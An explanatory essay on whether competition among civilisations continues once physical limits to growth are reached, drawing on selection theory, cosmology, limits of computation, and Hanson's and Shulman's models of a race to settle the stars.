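# Physical limits to growth and whether competition among agents ends when they are reached

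## What a mature steady state is and what selection requires

Finite energy, finite matter and the expansion of space limit how large any civilisation can become. Expansion carries distant galaxies out of range, so a probe leaving today could only ever reach part of the cosmos, called the reachable universe. Population and resource use therefore have to stop growing at some point. Philosophers, economists and evolutionary theorists disagree about what happens to competition when they do.

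Suppose every reachable star has an owner and nothing is left to invent. There are many owners, independent of one another, who differ in what they want and how they pursue it. They may include people or their descendants, states, firms, and minds that run on computers. After a million years, has competition continued to shape what the owners are like, or has the character of the first settlers lasted?

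### The end of invention and the end of expansion

In a mature steady state, technology has stopped improving and total resource use has stopped growing. Who owns which star, and what kinds of owners there are, may still change. These changes could continue for a very long time, but they could not be new forever. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that a closed system with finitely many possible states must either settle into one of them or start repeating itself.

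Invention could end in more than one way. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), defines technological maturity as the hypothetical point at which a civilisation has invented all major technologies. He expects change to slow well before then, as unexplored possibilities run short. Bostrom conjectures that civilisation will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless research effectively ceases. He allows that this could be false, because a machine consistent with physical law might still be too hard ever to develop, or researchers might continue indefinitely and never happen to build it. Research might also stop early, but this is the least stable case because a civilisation that has given up inventing can start again.

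Invention may also never end. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib grant that ideas could run out, but they cite Nielsen's argument that innovation in a field may start when its fundamental laws are found. For example, computer science got its foundation when mathematicians defined computation precisely, and no limit to what can follow from it is in sight.

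Expansion ends when nothing unclaimed remains within reach and total use has levelled off. It need not end when invention does. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could help civilisation develop many of the relevant technologies within years or decades, and that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small probes at close to light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. But the Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so those probes would need tens of thousands of years to reach its far side, and invention could finish long before expansion. Expansion could also end first, if owners divide up everything in reach while they are still finding better ways to use it.

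Whether a civilisation runs out of space or ideas first affects whether owners have any reason to trade with each other. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse have argued that if two parties each want as many resources as possible, value each additional unit equally and do not care when they get it, then no trade can benefit both, and the first division of resources is also the final one. Goldstein and Salib reply that the total value can still grow, because the parties can specialise and can invent more efficient uses for what they already hold. This seems right for a civilisation that has run out of space but not of ideas. In a mature steady state, only the gains from specialisation remain, and Goldstein and Salib's example of specialisation still depends on invention, because one civilisation does research on propulsion.

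The end of invention could also weaken competition in one way and strengthen it in another. MacAskill thinks it would remove a source of upheaval, since new technologies have often brought down whoever was on top. Guive Assadi, a researcher on AI governance, argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that technology now changes too quickly for the institutions best suited to any one level of it to spread everywhere, and that if technology slowed or stopped, selection might have time to spread them. The two claims are compatible, because owners could be safer from sudden shocks and more exposed to small, persistent differences in how well each of them does.

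### What selection requires

Selection is a change in the mix of types that occurs because some types persist, copy themselves or gain resources more than others. *The Units of Selection* (1970), by the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, gives the usual statement of what selection requires. It reduces Darwin's scheme to variation (individuals differ), inheritance (offspring resemble their parents) and differential success (some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* illustrates this with wolves. Some wolves have longer legs, and their pups inherit them. Long-legged wolves catch prey that shorter-legged wolves would narrowly miss, so they raise more pups. The next generation has longer legs on average, and the process repeats.

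Selection would not change wolves' legs if all the wolves had identical legs, if leg length depended only on how well a pup happened to eat, or if the prey were so slow that any wolf could catch it. So anyone who thinks selection stops in a mature steady state has to say which of its conditions no longer holds: variation, inheritance or differential success. MacAskill's essay suggests some candidates. Owners who cannot lose their stars would all persist equally well, which removes differential success. Owners who design successors with exactly their own values would cut off new variation, but they would also make inheritance perfect, and selection could still act on the differences among the original owners.

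Selection does not require scarcity. Lewontin writes that competition for a resource in short supply is "not integral to the argument". Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. He also borrows Darwin's example of a plant at the edge of a desert, which struggles against drought rather than against neighbouring plants.

It is less clear whether selection needs reproduction, which matters here because very long-lived owners might never have offspring. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) considers a population of two types, A and B, in which nobody reproduces during some interval and the Bs die of disease faster than the As. The mix shifts towards A. Lewontin's later wording of his conditions, reproduced in *Evolution and Natural Selection*, refers to numbers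 of offspring and so excludes this case. Godfrey-Smith largely agrees with excluding it, because culling of this kind is only part of evolution by natural selection. For the owners of stars, the label matters less than the result, since one type still replaces another. But culling can only remove differences that already exist, so it stops changing the mix once the last B is gone.

Outside biology, copying can take the place of birth. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) restates inheritance as "retention", which requires only that each version of a thing resemble the version before. He gives the example of web browsers. Users left Internet Explorer for browsers such as Chrome, and Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome. The successful design spread because a rival adopted it. Owners in a mature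 steady state could change in the same way, without anyone dying, if the less successful imitated the more successful.

### Growth is an average, selection is a spread

The dispute depends on the distinction between growth, which is the average success of a population, and selection, which is the spread of success within it. Either can be zero while the other is not.

In an example from Godfrey-Smith, type A splits in two every day and type B every two days, and neither ever runs short of anything. Starting from one of each, there are 1,024 As and 32 Bs after ten days, so A has gone from half of the population to 97 per cent. If B had also split every day, the population would have grown more, but the proportions would have stayed the same.

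Selection can continue when average growth is zero. Suppose an island has a hundred estates and no spare land. Families that save own fifty estates, families that spend own the other fifty, and each family passes its habits on to its children. If the savers buy ten estates from the spenders over a century, the total is still a hundred, but the split is now sixty to forty. Lewontin reports something similar in maize, where pollen with a gene called waxy fertilises only 62 per cent as many ovules as ordinary pollen. Only one grain can fertilise each ovule, so a gain for one kind of pollen is a loss for the other.

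The end of growth therefore does not by itself determine whether selection continues. That depends on turnover, the rate at which new holders replace old ones. Selection required sales in the island example and a new generation in the maize example, and owners who never die, sell or lose anything would supply neither. This can be stated exactly with the mathematics of a constant population.

### Three meanings of "competition"

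When people say that competition will or will not end, they may mean selection among types, poverty through crowding, or conflict over holdings. Thomas Malthus, the English economist, worried about poverty through crowding. He argued in 1798 that population tends to press against the food supply. In his account, population grows until it reaches carrying capacity, the largest population that a given flow of resources can sustain, and everybody lives at subsistence, with just enough to replace themselves. Conflict over holdings includes both war and the cost of arming against it.

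All three were present in the rise of farming, as Assadi tells it. Farming produced more food from the same land than foraging did, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights with foragers over territory. The foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Yet early farmers were worse off than foragers, with more malnutrition and disease. Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen this change if they had been able to choose.

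These kinds of competition can occur separately. Lewontin's bacteria undergo selection even though resources are plentiful. A population of exact copies could grow until its members lived at subsistence, but without variation there would be no selection. Two rich powers with the same values and stable populations could still go to war over a star. An argument that rules out one kind of competition may therefore not rule out the others. Even if nobody can profitably conquer a star system, for instance, its owner may still let it become crowded.

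### Why a single ruler would change the question

All of this assumes many independent agents with no one in charge. According to Assadi, a world government could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that hardly anyone wants. Agents might still compete under it, as firms now compete for customers, but the government could choose what that competition rewards.

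There is also a more basic reason, which can be seen in an objection to the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that the living Earth is a single self-regulating system. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) recounts the argument by Richard Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould that Gaia could not have evolved by natural selection, because there is only one Gaia and it has no daughter planets. A sole owner of the reachable universe would be in a similar position. It would have no other owners to differ from or compete with for resources, and whatever it valued would last as long as it stayed in control and did not change its mind.

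In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of one of MacAskill's books, the economist Robin Hanson distinguishes two reasons values might stop changing. An immortal power might take over and forbid deviation, or decentralised competition in a stable universe might eventually settle on the values that are most "fit". Hanson complains that MacAskill conflates the two. Only decentralised competition is at issue here, although the boundary is not sharp. An agreement strong enough to bind every owner could suppress competition about as well as a government could, and Assadi concedes that it may be hard to tell the two apart.

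### The three positions

MacAskill is the main proponent of the view that competition fades once nothing is left to claim. In his Forethought essay, he argues that invention would then no longer upset anyone's position, and that whoever first receives star systems could keep them indefinitely if they prove much easier to defend than to seize.

Others expect fixed resources to bring back life at subsistence or make every gain someone else's loss. Assadi, following Hanson, suggests that modern prosperity may be a brief interlude between two Malthusian ages. Bostrom wrote that if the human habitat were frozen as it is now, "Malthus would eventually be vindicated".

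Goldstein and Salib defend a version of the third view, that competition lasts but leaves room for variety and cooperation. They expect very different kinds of agents to keep trading because each is better at some things than others. They also expect democratic institutions to let groups with conflicting values compromise instead of fighting.

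## The physical ceiling on growth

The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for so long that continued growth looks normal. In *Limits To Growth*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson calculated what another ten thousand years of it would require. An economy that doubles every fifteen years would double about 667 times in that period, growing by a factor of roughly 10²⁰⁰ (a 1 followed by 200 zeros). The Milky Way contains about 10⁷⁰ atoms, and Hanson rounds the present population to ten billion. On these figures, each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living, or one person 10¹⁴⁰ times as rich, or some mix of the two.

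Slower growth mainly delays the point at which the limit is reached. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, assumes growth of only 2 per cent a year. At that rate the economy doubles every 35 years, and after 8,200 years there would be several economies the size of today's world economy for every atom in the galaxy. Counting all of the galaxy's atoms is generous, because nothing could cross the Milky Way in 8,200 years.

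Growth in energy use hits a limit sooner. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) reports a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, who assumed growth of 2.3 per cent a year, or tenfold each century. Within about 1,350 years people would use all the output of the Sun, and within 2,500 years that of every star in the galaxy. Switching from sunlight to fusion would not help, since after 1,400 years the reactors would have to produce more power than the Sun.

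### Can value grow without matter?

The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2009) that economics is about value, not matter. If people accept vivid virtual goods as substitutes for real ones, he argued, everyone could rule a simulated utopia, and growth of 1 or even 10 per cent a year could continue forever.

Hanson answered by asking what gambles a person would accept for such riches. Suppose someone values income by its square root, so that four times the income is only twice as good. Subsistence income then has a value of 1, twenty times subsistence (Hanson's figure for the world average) has a value of about 4.5, and 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence has a value of 10⁷⁰. This person should give up a certain rise from subsistence to the world average for a gamble that pays the largest income only if 69 ten-sided dice all show a 1. The chance of winning is 1 in 10⁶⁹, but the gamble's expected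 value is still 10, more than twice that of the average income. Hanson doubts that creatures like us could enjoy anything that much.

Caplan then imagined on Econlib a universe with one inhabitant and an excellent virtual reality machine in which whatever he thinks happens, and asked why we shouldn't call his standard of living infinitely higher than ours. Hanson replied, in an addition to the Overcoming Bias post, that this person would then have to be willing to give up half his income for an arbitrarily small chance of using the machine, and that he probably wouldn't be.

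Karnofsky tries to be as generous as possible to Caplan's side. He supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as the world economy now produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy becomes a person whose whole year consists of such seconds. At 2 per cent growth, the economy would reach that level in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky's figure is 9,150 because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but the error adds only a century or so.) For that growth to continue for another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to become some 20 billion times better.

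The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting under Hanson's post, pointed out a different gap, which is that nobody knows how much value a region of space can contain or how quickly that limit rises with the region's size. Physicists conjecture that any region has only finitely many distinguishable states, which would mean that a limit exists, but the conjecture could be false, and some arrangements of matter might have infinite value. Value might also rise faster than the matter used, so that a mind with a million times the computation of a human brain would have far more than a million times the welfare.

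Hanson's argument is therefore not a proof, and Karnofsky says the same of his own. But these possibilities give little reason to expect steady growth. Karnofsky thinks that anyone who understood how to arrange matter for the most value would soon arrange all of it that way, so value would jump towards the maximum and then stop growing. A better arrangement also wouldn't create more stars. Simulated utopias run on computers, and rival owners could still compete for the energy to power them.

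### The limits on computation

Erasing information takes energy. When a computer resets a bit of memory that might be 0 or 1, it destroys the record of which it was, and the disorder it removes has to leave the memory, usually as heat released into the surroundings. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit, called Landauer's limit, is kT ln 2, where T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 2.7 kelvins, the present temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang, it is 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules, so a joule could erase about a hundred times as many bits.

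A computer can avoid most erasures by keeping its intermediate results, outputting the answer, and then retracing its steps to its original state, as Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković explain in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. It must still erase bits to correct errors and to make blank memory. Each erasure uses energy, so a civilisation with finite energy can perform only finitely many.

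Energy also limits the speed of computation. A system with energy E needs at least πħ/2E of time to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, so it can perform at most 6 × 10³³ operations per second for each joule it contains. The physicist Seth Lloyd used this limit to calculate that a one-kilogram computer with all its mass converted into energy could perform about 10⁵¹ operations per second on 10³¹ bits. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that computers would reach this limit in about 250 years if their power kept doubling every two years. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated that no civilisation could keep up that pace for more than 600 years, even if it spread into space at the speed of light.

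Counting atoms may still understate what is possible. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, suggested in Unenumerated's *staving off cosmic malthus* (2009) that photons could store far more information than atoms. He estimated that converting the Sun's protons and neutrons into light, if that were possible, would yield photons able to hold 10⁹⁷ bits, or about 10⁴⁰ bits for each atom in the solar system. At Hanson's growth rate, 133 doublings would use up this capacity in 2,000 years. Szabo concluded that population growth would eventually meet Malthusian limits if Darwinian competition in reproduction continued. Settling space would only delay this, because a sphere that expands at constant speed contains eight times as much after twice the time, and anything that doubles at regular intervals will eventually outgrow it.

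### How much of the universe is within reach

Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Gravity holds planets, galaxies and small groups of galaxies together, but the distances between groups grow. According to the standard cosmological model, these distances will eventually double every 12 billion years.

This limits how far anything can travel. On a map that shows every galaxy at its present distance, a ray of light leaving Earth today crosses about 8.6 billion light years in the first 12 billion years. By then the real distances have doubled, so the light crosses only half as much of the map in the next 12 billion years, a quarter as much in the 12 billion after that, and so on. The total never exceeds about 17 billion light years. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) gives the more exact figure of 16.5 billion, which is slightly smaller because space is now expanding faster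 than its eventual rate.

Light leaving today can eventually reach anything now within a distance of c∫dt/a(t), integrated from now to the end of time, where c is the speed of light and a(t) is the size of space relative to its size today. This limit exists only if the expansion of the universe is accelerating (*Viaggiu holographic dark energy in light of DESI DR2*, 2026). About 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, lie within it. These galaxies are less than 5 per cent of those now visible from Earth, and about three become unreachable every year.

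Ord points out that three galaxies a year is a very small proportion to lose. Waiting a million years would lose 0.02 per cent of the total, and waiting a billion years about 20 per cent. A lone civilisation could spend millions of years improving its spacecraft and gain more than it lost through the delay, though civilisations racing each other for the same galaxies might not feel free to wait.

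Spacecraft travel more slowly than light, which greatly reduces the total. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated how far self-copying probes could get if launched straight at their targets and left to coast.

| Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Greatest distance, in billions of light years | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 116 million |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million |
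| 99% | 13.3 | 4.13 billion |

These totals are lower than Ord's partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies and partly because the expansion of space slows a coasting probe. Ord considers travellers who stop along the way and accelerate again. At half the speed of light, they could reach about 8 billion light years, half as far as light and twice the distance in the table. According to *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity* (2022), a craft must exceed 1 per cent of the speed of light to get beyond the nearby Virgo cluster. That is a hundred times the speed of the chemical rockets launched so far.

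Eventually nobody will be able to travel between groups of galaxies. Our group, the Local Group, has about 55. Ord estimates that in around 150 billion years the gap to the nearest neighbouring group will be growing too fast even for light to cross, and other estimates run from 100 to 175 billion. By then the Milky Way and Andromeda will have merged, and other groups will have become isolated too. Before then, nearby groups could exchange hundreds of messages and replies. Afterwards they could not trade, copy each other's successes or go to war.

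Isolation therefore ends competition between groups without anyone's agreement, but competition within a group could last far longer. The smallest stars burn for trillions of years, and new ones will still be forming a trillion years from now.

### If dark energy is fading

All of these distances assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density as space expands. Observations published in 2025, mainly from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), have put that in doubt. DESI has measured more than 30 million galaxies and quasars. *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) combined DESI data with other observations and found compelling evidence that dark energy is now decaying.

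How much of the universe can be reached depends on w, the pressure of dark energy divided by its energy density. If dark energy is constant, w is −1. Ord explains that the reachable universe stays finite if w is anywhere between −1 and −1/3, but that this would no longer hold at higher values. One fit to the DESI data, in *A DESI universe with time-dependent dark energy is 119 Myr younger than a ΛCDM universe* (Cahill 2025), puts w at about −0.75 today, which is within Ord's range. But in the fitted formula w rises as space expands, and it has passed −1/3 by the time distances have grown by half. By the time they have doubled, dark energy has fallen to about 27 per cent of its present density. These projections extrapolate from a straight-line fit to the past and could easily be wrong.

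*Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) sets out three possible futures after DESI:

- Dark energy might recover its strength, so that expansion continues and ends in a "Big Rip". In such cases, the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) explains, the boundary of reach shrinks to nothing and even atoms might come apart.
- It might fade almost to zero, leaving matter to govern the expansion again.
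- It might turn negative, in which case the universe would stop expanding and collapse. One model that Gialamas and colleagues tested gives a 93.8 per cent preference for a future change of this sort, which might end in collapse.

An outlying analysis, *Questioning Cosmic Acceleration with DESI* (2025), finds that the universe's expansion may already be slowing and will stop in a "Big Stall".

If dark energy fades away, Ord's 20 billion galaxies become a minimum. Expansion would slow, light could eventually reach any galaxy, and groups of galaxies would not become permanently isolated. But growth still could not stay exponential. In a universe governed by matter, distances grow in proportion to time raised to the power of two-thirds. In the long run, the range of light, measured in present-day distances, then grows as the cube root of time, so the volume it can reach grows only in proportion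 to time. Even at the speed of light, a civilisation that had been expanding for 100 billion years would need roughly another 50 billion to double its territory, and each later doubling would take longer. Its percentage growth rate would fall towards zero, but growth would never stop, because there would always be something left to claim.

Collapse would have the opposite effect on planning, because it would impose a deadline and bring distant galaxies back together. *Quintessential α-attractors, updated* (2026) notes that upcoming data from DESI and the Euclid, Rubin and Roman telescopes could confirm that dark energy is changing or support a constant instead. The standard prediction is still a finite reachable universe with isolated groups of galaxies. That prediction is less secure than it was when Ord wrote, but the argument that rapid growth must end does not depend on it.

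### Starlight and stored energy

Most of the energy in reach is a stock, like the coal in a mine, and its owner decides how fast to use it. Sunlight is a flow, which arrives whether or not anyone collects it. Discussions of life among the stars often measure civilisations by flow, such as the 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts that the Sun emits.

Stars turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light over their lifetimes. A civilisation could get more by dropping matter into a black hole, since the disc of hot material spiralling in converts 5.7 per cent of its mass into light, at least fifty times as much as a star does. Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, estimates that stars hold under 10 per cent of ordinary matter and that most of the rest is thin gas. He imagines civilisations that feed this gas to microscopic black holes, which would turn it into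 radiation. Nobody knows whether this is practical. If it is, the starlight lost before settlers arrive hardly matters, and their main resource is mass.

Dark energy might be an exception to these limits. Ord observes that if anyone could extract useful energy from it, the supply would grow without bound as space expanded. Sandberg and colleagues think dark energy is unusable in principle.

The difference matters because a stock has no natural rate of use. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation that holds a supercluster, a collection of galaxy groups and clusters, and spreads the energy in its ordinary matter over 10³³ years. It would have only 5.7 × 10²¹ watts to use, about 1/67,000 of the Sun's current output.

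### Saving energy for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues propose that advanced civilisations would choose to use their resources slowly and save most of them for more than a trillion years. They call this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through a hot season. They suggest that we may not have seen any aliens because the aliens are asleep.

The idea rests on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which is lower in colder surroundings. The background radiation cools as space expands. If dark energy is constant, the cooling stops after about 1.4 trillion years, at 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvins. A joule would then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can at today's background temperature. By this reckoning, the mass of the Earth, saved until then, could power more computation than the whole observable universe could if used now.

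Using energy slowly would also help, because a computer that uses energy quickly heats up. Its working temperature rises with the fourth root of its power, so cutting the power by a factor of 10,000 allows ten times as many erasures in total. At the lowest temperatures, a computer the size of a supercluster would need 10¹⁷ years to cool down after erasing a single bit. Ord doubts that anyone could build hardware that works at such temperatures, and treats the 10³⁰ figure as an upper bound.

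Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the hypothesis wrongly assumes a computer has to release its disorder (entropy) into the background radiation, which is why the temperature of the sky matters. A civilisation with a hot tank of gas and a cold one could instead run an engine between them to clear a computer's memory, moving the disorder into the cold tank until the two tanks reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase is (S_max − S)/(k ln 2), where S is the entropy of the tanks at the start and S_max is the most they can contain. This number does not depend on the temperature of the sky, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting for the sky to cool. The universe today is full of hot and cold things that could serve as tanks.

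They conclude that waiting would help only after a civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and brought it all to one temperature. It could then exploit only the temperature difference between this matter and the cooling sky. A civilisation that used each small drop in the sky's temperature as it came would gain almost nothing, because the yield depends on the square of the drop. If the steps were ten times smaller, there would be ten times as many, but each would yield a hundredth as much. A civilisation that waited for the final temperature would gain far more.

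This seems a good reply to the claim that civilisations should be asleep now, but they would still have reason to be frugal. The reply assumes that they run their engines reversibly and store the disorder in matter they control. If they release heat into the sky while it is still relatively warm, they lose some of what they could have gained later. Bennett and colleagues also show that cold, used-up matter would remain worth claiming, because its owner could build containers from it and trap background radiation inside. The falling temperature of the sky therefore gives civilisations an extra incentive to take over as much of the universe as possible. On this account, they would not run out of things to claim until they had claimed the used-up matter too.

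### A steady state that runs down

Both sides of that dispute accept that the total is finite, which poses a problem for the idea of a mature steady state. A civilisation living on starlight could hold its consumption constant for as long as the stars lasted. One living on stored mass could also hold its consumption constant, perhaps for far longer than the present age of the universe, but it would be depleting its reserves the whole time.

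A fixed store of energy has no single carrying capacity. If each person uses p watts, a store of E joules lasts N people E/(Np) seconds. A store that could support a billion people for a trillion years could support two billion for half as long. Crowding would depend on how fast the owner chose to use the energy, as well as on how much energy there was.

Owners could also differ in how long they last, even if none takes anything from the others. Suppose two owners have equal stores, and one uses its store twice as fast and supports twice as many people. Its people make up two-thirds of the total until its store runs out, and then only the slower owner's people are left. Which owner appears to have the advantage therefore depends on when the people are counted. The slower owner also has to protect its store for twice as long, and if it expected someone to seize what it had saved, it would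 have a reason to use the store faster.

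## The case that competition eases once nothing is left to claim

While unclaimed stars remain, settlers are under pressure to hurry, because whatever one leaves alone another can take. This frontier race to settle unclaimed stars and galaxies first might favour settlers who care about nothing except getting there. MacAskill and others who expect competition to fade can point out that the race must end, but they also need a reason to think that settlers with other aims would survive until then.

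### How a race selects for speed

Hanson (1998) modelled the race mathematically in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. In his model, useful resources lie in "oases", such as stars, with almost empty space between them. A spacecraft called a seed lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later launches seeds of its own. Nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis before reaching it, so the first seed to land gets it. All colonists have the same technology, which has stopped improving, but they differ in their values, and each colony does as it likes.

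The journey also has to be made in many steps. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson's less technical version from ten years later, assumes that no seed can reliably and quickly travel a million light years in one trip. Seeds fail more often the farther they go, so the fastest way to cover a great distance is to stop often, build up resources and launch again.

A colony that waits longer before launching seeds can launch more of them, but they leave later. Let R be the resources it has built up when it launches, C the resources used per seed, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. Each colony then founds R/(CA) new colonies on average. If the next colony is a distance x away, and the time from one landing to the next is T, the lineage advances at a speed of x/T. The colonists who win at the frontier maximize x/T while keeping R/(CA) at 1 or more, since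 a lineage that falls below 1 dies out.

Suppose that every colony at the front launches 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives, so each colony founds two more. One lineage starts launching earlier, when each of its colonies can produce only 500 seeds. Its colonies found only one more each, but they move on sooner, and after enough generations they are ahead of everyone else. Hanson concludes that colonies at a stable frontier have no spare growth left to give up for speed. On average, exactly one seed from each colony survives to found another, whether the colony launches ten seeds or ten trillion.

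Tough seeds are valuable in such a race. If a seed faces a constant risk of destruction per light year and only one in a trillion survives the trip, halving that risk raises the survival rate to one in a million. A colony would gain by making its seeds twice as tough even if each then took hundreds of thousands of times as many resources to make.

Colonists at the front devote almost no resources to luxuries. They grow as fast as they can and ignore what happens to an oasis after their seeds have left. Their lives are about as hard as those of most wild animals today, though Hanson adds that they may still find happiness in them. Those behind them could not easily slow them down, because threats and rewards from home would arrive too late to matter. A strong central government could hold everyone to one pace, but only if it acted before a varied group of colonists got away.

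Hanson doesn't claim much certainty about this. He estimates at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

### How much the race would burn

Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick tree trunks mostly untouched. The kindling is whatever colonists can use quickly. They would skip a project such as collecting most of a star's light or extracting its mass if the benefits took too long to arrive.

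Neither version of the model estimates what share of all resources would be lost, and the share could be tiny. A colony that used all the light of a Sun-like star for a thousand years before launching would consume about a ten-millionth of what the star emits in its lifetime. The loss would be much greater if colonists could convert stars into energy quickly, for example with the microscopic black holes that Olson imagines.

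Burning more fuel to go faster also brings smaller and smaller gains. Ignoring the expansion of space, a probe at 99 per cent of the speed of light would reach a galaxy 10 billion light years away about 100 million years after a light signal sent at the same moment. At 99.9 per cent it would arrive 10 million years after the signal, and at 99.9999 per cent only 10,000 years after. Each extra nine takes more than three times as much energy per kilogram and saves a tenth as much time as the one before. A lead of 10,000 years is enough to claim a star, but in that time the first to arrive could spread through only a small part of a galaxy the size of the Milky Way.

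Rivals could instead use their resources to send thousands of probes to each target, with warships to escort them. It is much less clear how quickly the returns from adding more probes and warships would fall. Hanson's model may therefore correctly predict who wins at the front without settling whether the race wastes most of the universe or almost none of it.

The model also depends on many generations of colonies, because selection acts with each round of landing and launching. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly straight to distant galaxies. If such voyages are possible, settlers could probably reach every star in the Milky Way in one or two trips, leaving hardly any rounds of selection. Selection might still act repeatedly if probes gathered matter and copied themselves in flight. A swarm of such probes could settle a whole galaxy on arrival, while a single probe that had to land and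 spread from star to star would need tens of thousands of years.

### Falling behind and staying behind

Even when all colonists use the fastest strategy, luck puts some ahead of others. Most gradually fall behind the front and find the best oases already taken. Hanson expects them to stay longer at each stop, accept poorer oases, and send out more seeds, at lower speeds and over shorter distances. They would also devote more resources to watching and fighting rivals, which would slow them further.

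In an intense race, those who had fallen behind would also risk a very low speed for a chance at a very high one, because a moderate speed could not get them back to the front. Some might cooperate closely. Hanson imagines "threads" of related colonies that avoid sending seeds to the same targets and keep outsiders away.

If everyone kept chasing the front, they would leave behind a region of abandoned colonies and wrecked seeds. The 1998 model predicts roughly this, and Hanson uses it to explain how our part of the galaxy could look untouched even if aliens had once passed through. He adds that slower waves of colonists might follow the first and use what it left. A second wave from the same origin, moving at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, would at any time have reached about half the volume the first had. He did not model these waves in detail, and he called this perhaps the most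 serious gap in his analysis.

Colonists could fill the empty region far behind the front by diverting a tiny fraction of their resources there, and still remain competitive at the front for a long time. If a few settlers stayed at every oasis, or even at a few rare ones, their descendants would soon develop nearly all the oases nearby. Hanson assumes that sending seeds takes so many resources that conquering a developed oasis would use up far more than it gained. The first settlers at an oasis could then repel invaders indefinitely.

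Who eventually owns a region would thus depend on who had chosen to stay. Suppose two types each make up half of the frontier. One leaves settlers at one oasis in 1,000 and the other at one in 10,000. Neither loses much speed, but the first founds ten times as many lasting settlements and would probably end up with most of the region. Selection at the front only weakly discourages leaving settlers behind, so Hanson expects the settlers' way of life to be somewhat arbitrary.

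This gives some unexpected support to the view that competition eases. The race shapes the colonists at the front, but most of the volume ends up far behind them, where the race has little influence on what the owners are like. Hanson allows that selection among the settled colonists might eventually favour some over others, but he leaves that question aside.

### Expand first, spend later

Hanson's settlers stay behind despite selection, and their character is largely accidental. In 2012, Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term future, argued that a civilisation could plan to compete at the front and still keep its own aims. He imagined two neighbours that begin to expand at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible.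 If the Locusts were certain to capture almost everything, the Eudaimonians could do little about it. But if the two split the universe evenly and without waste, the result could be half as good for the Eudaimonians as having all of it.

Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts. The Eudaimonians could expand at nearly full speed until they reached the most distant galaxies within range, and only then turn resources into good lives. Until that point, their probes would differ from the Locusts' only in carrying instructions for the later stage.

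Those instructions would weigh very little. Any probe that can cross between galaxies and build more probes needs an artificial intelligence to run it, detailed maps of the sky and a library of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes in all (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to eventually create good lives might add a billionth to this. An instruction to obey later messages from home could be shorter still. The equipment for building, navigation and protection against impacts might weigh orders of magnitude more than the data storage, so the instructions would add an even smaller fraction to the probe's total mass.

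Shulman put the loss of speed at perhaps one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, about 1/400 of the distance from the Sun to the nearest star. Collisions with meteorites, radiation from supernovae and the uneven spacing of stars would all affect the result more.

The figure of a trillionth is a guess, not based on a probe design, but the conclusion would hold with a much larger handicap. At one part in a billion, the Eudaimonians would be ten light years behind after 10 billion light years, about the distance to a nearby star. At one part in a million, they would be 10,000 light years behind. They would lose some stars in the last galaxies they reached but still hold most of what they set out to claim.

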